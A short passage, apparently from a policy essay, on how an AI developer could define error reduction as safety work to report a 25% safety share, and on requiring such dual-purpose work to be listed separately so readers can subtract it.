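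Such protection would let the developer in the example write a rule that counts reducing factual errors as safety work, and then report 25% without breaking any law. But if the developer also had to list those ten percentage points separately as dual-purpose work, readers who disagreed with its definition could subtract them.
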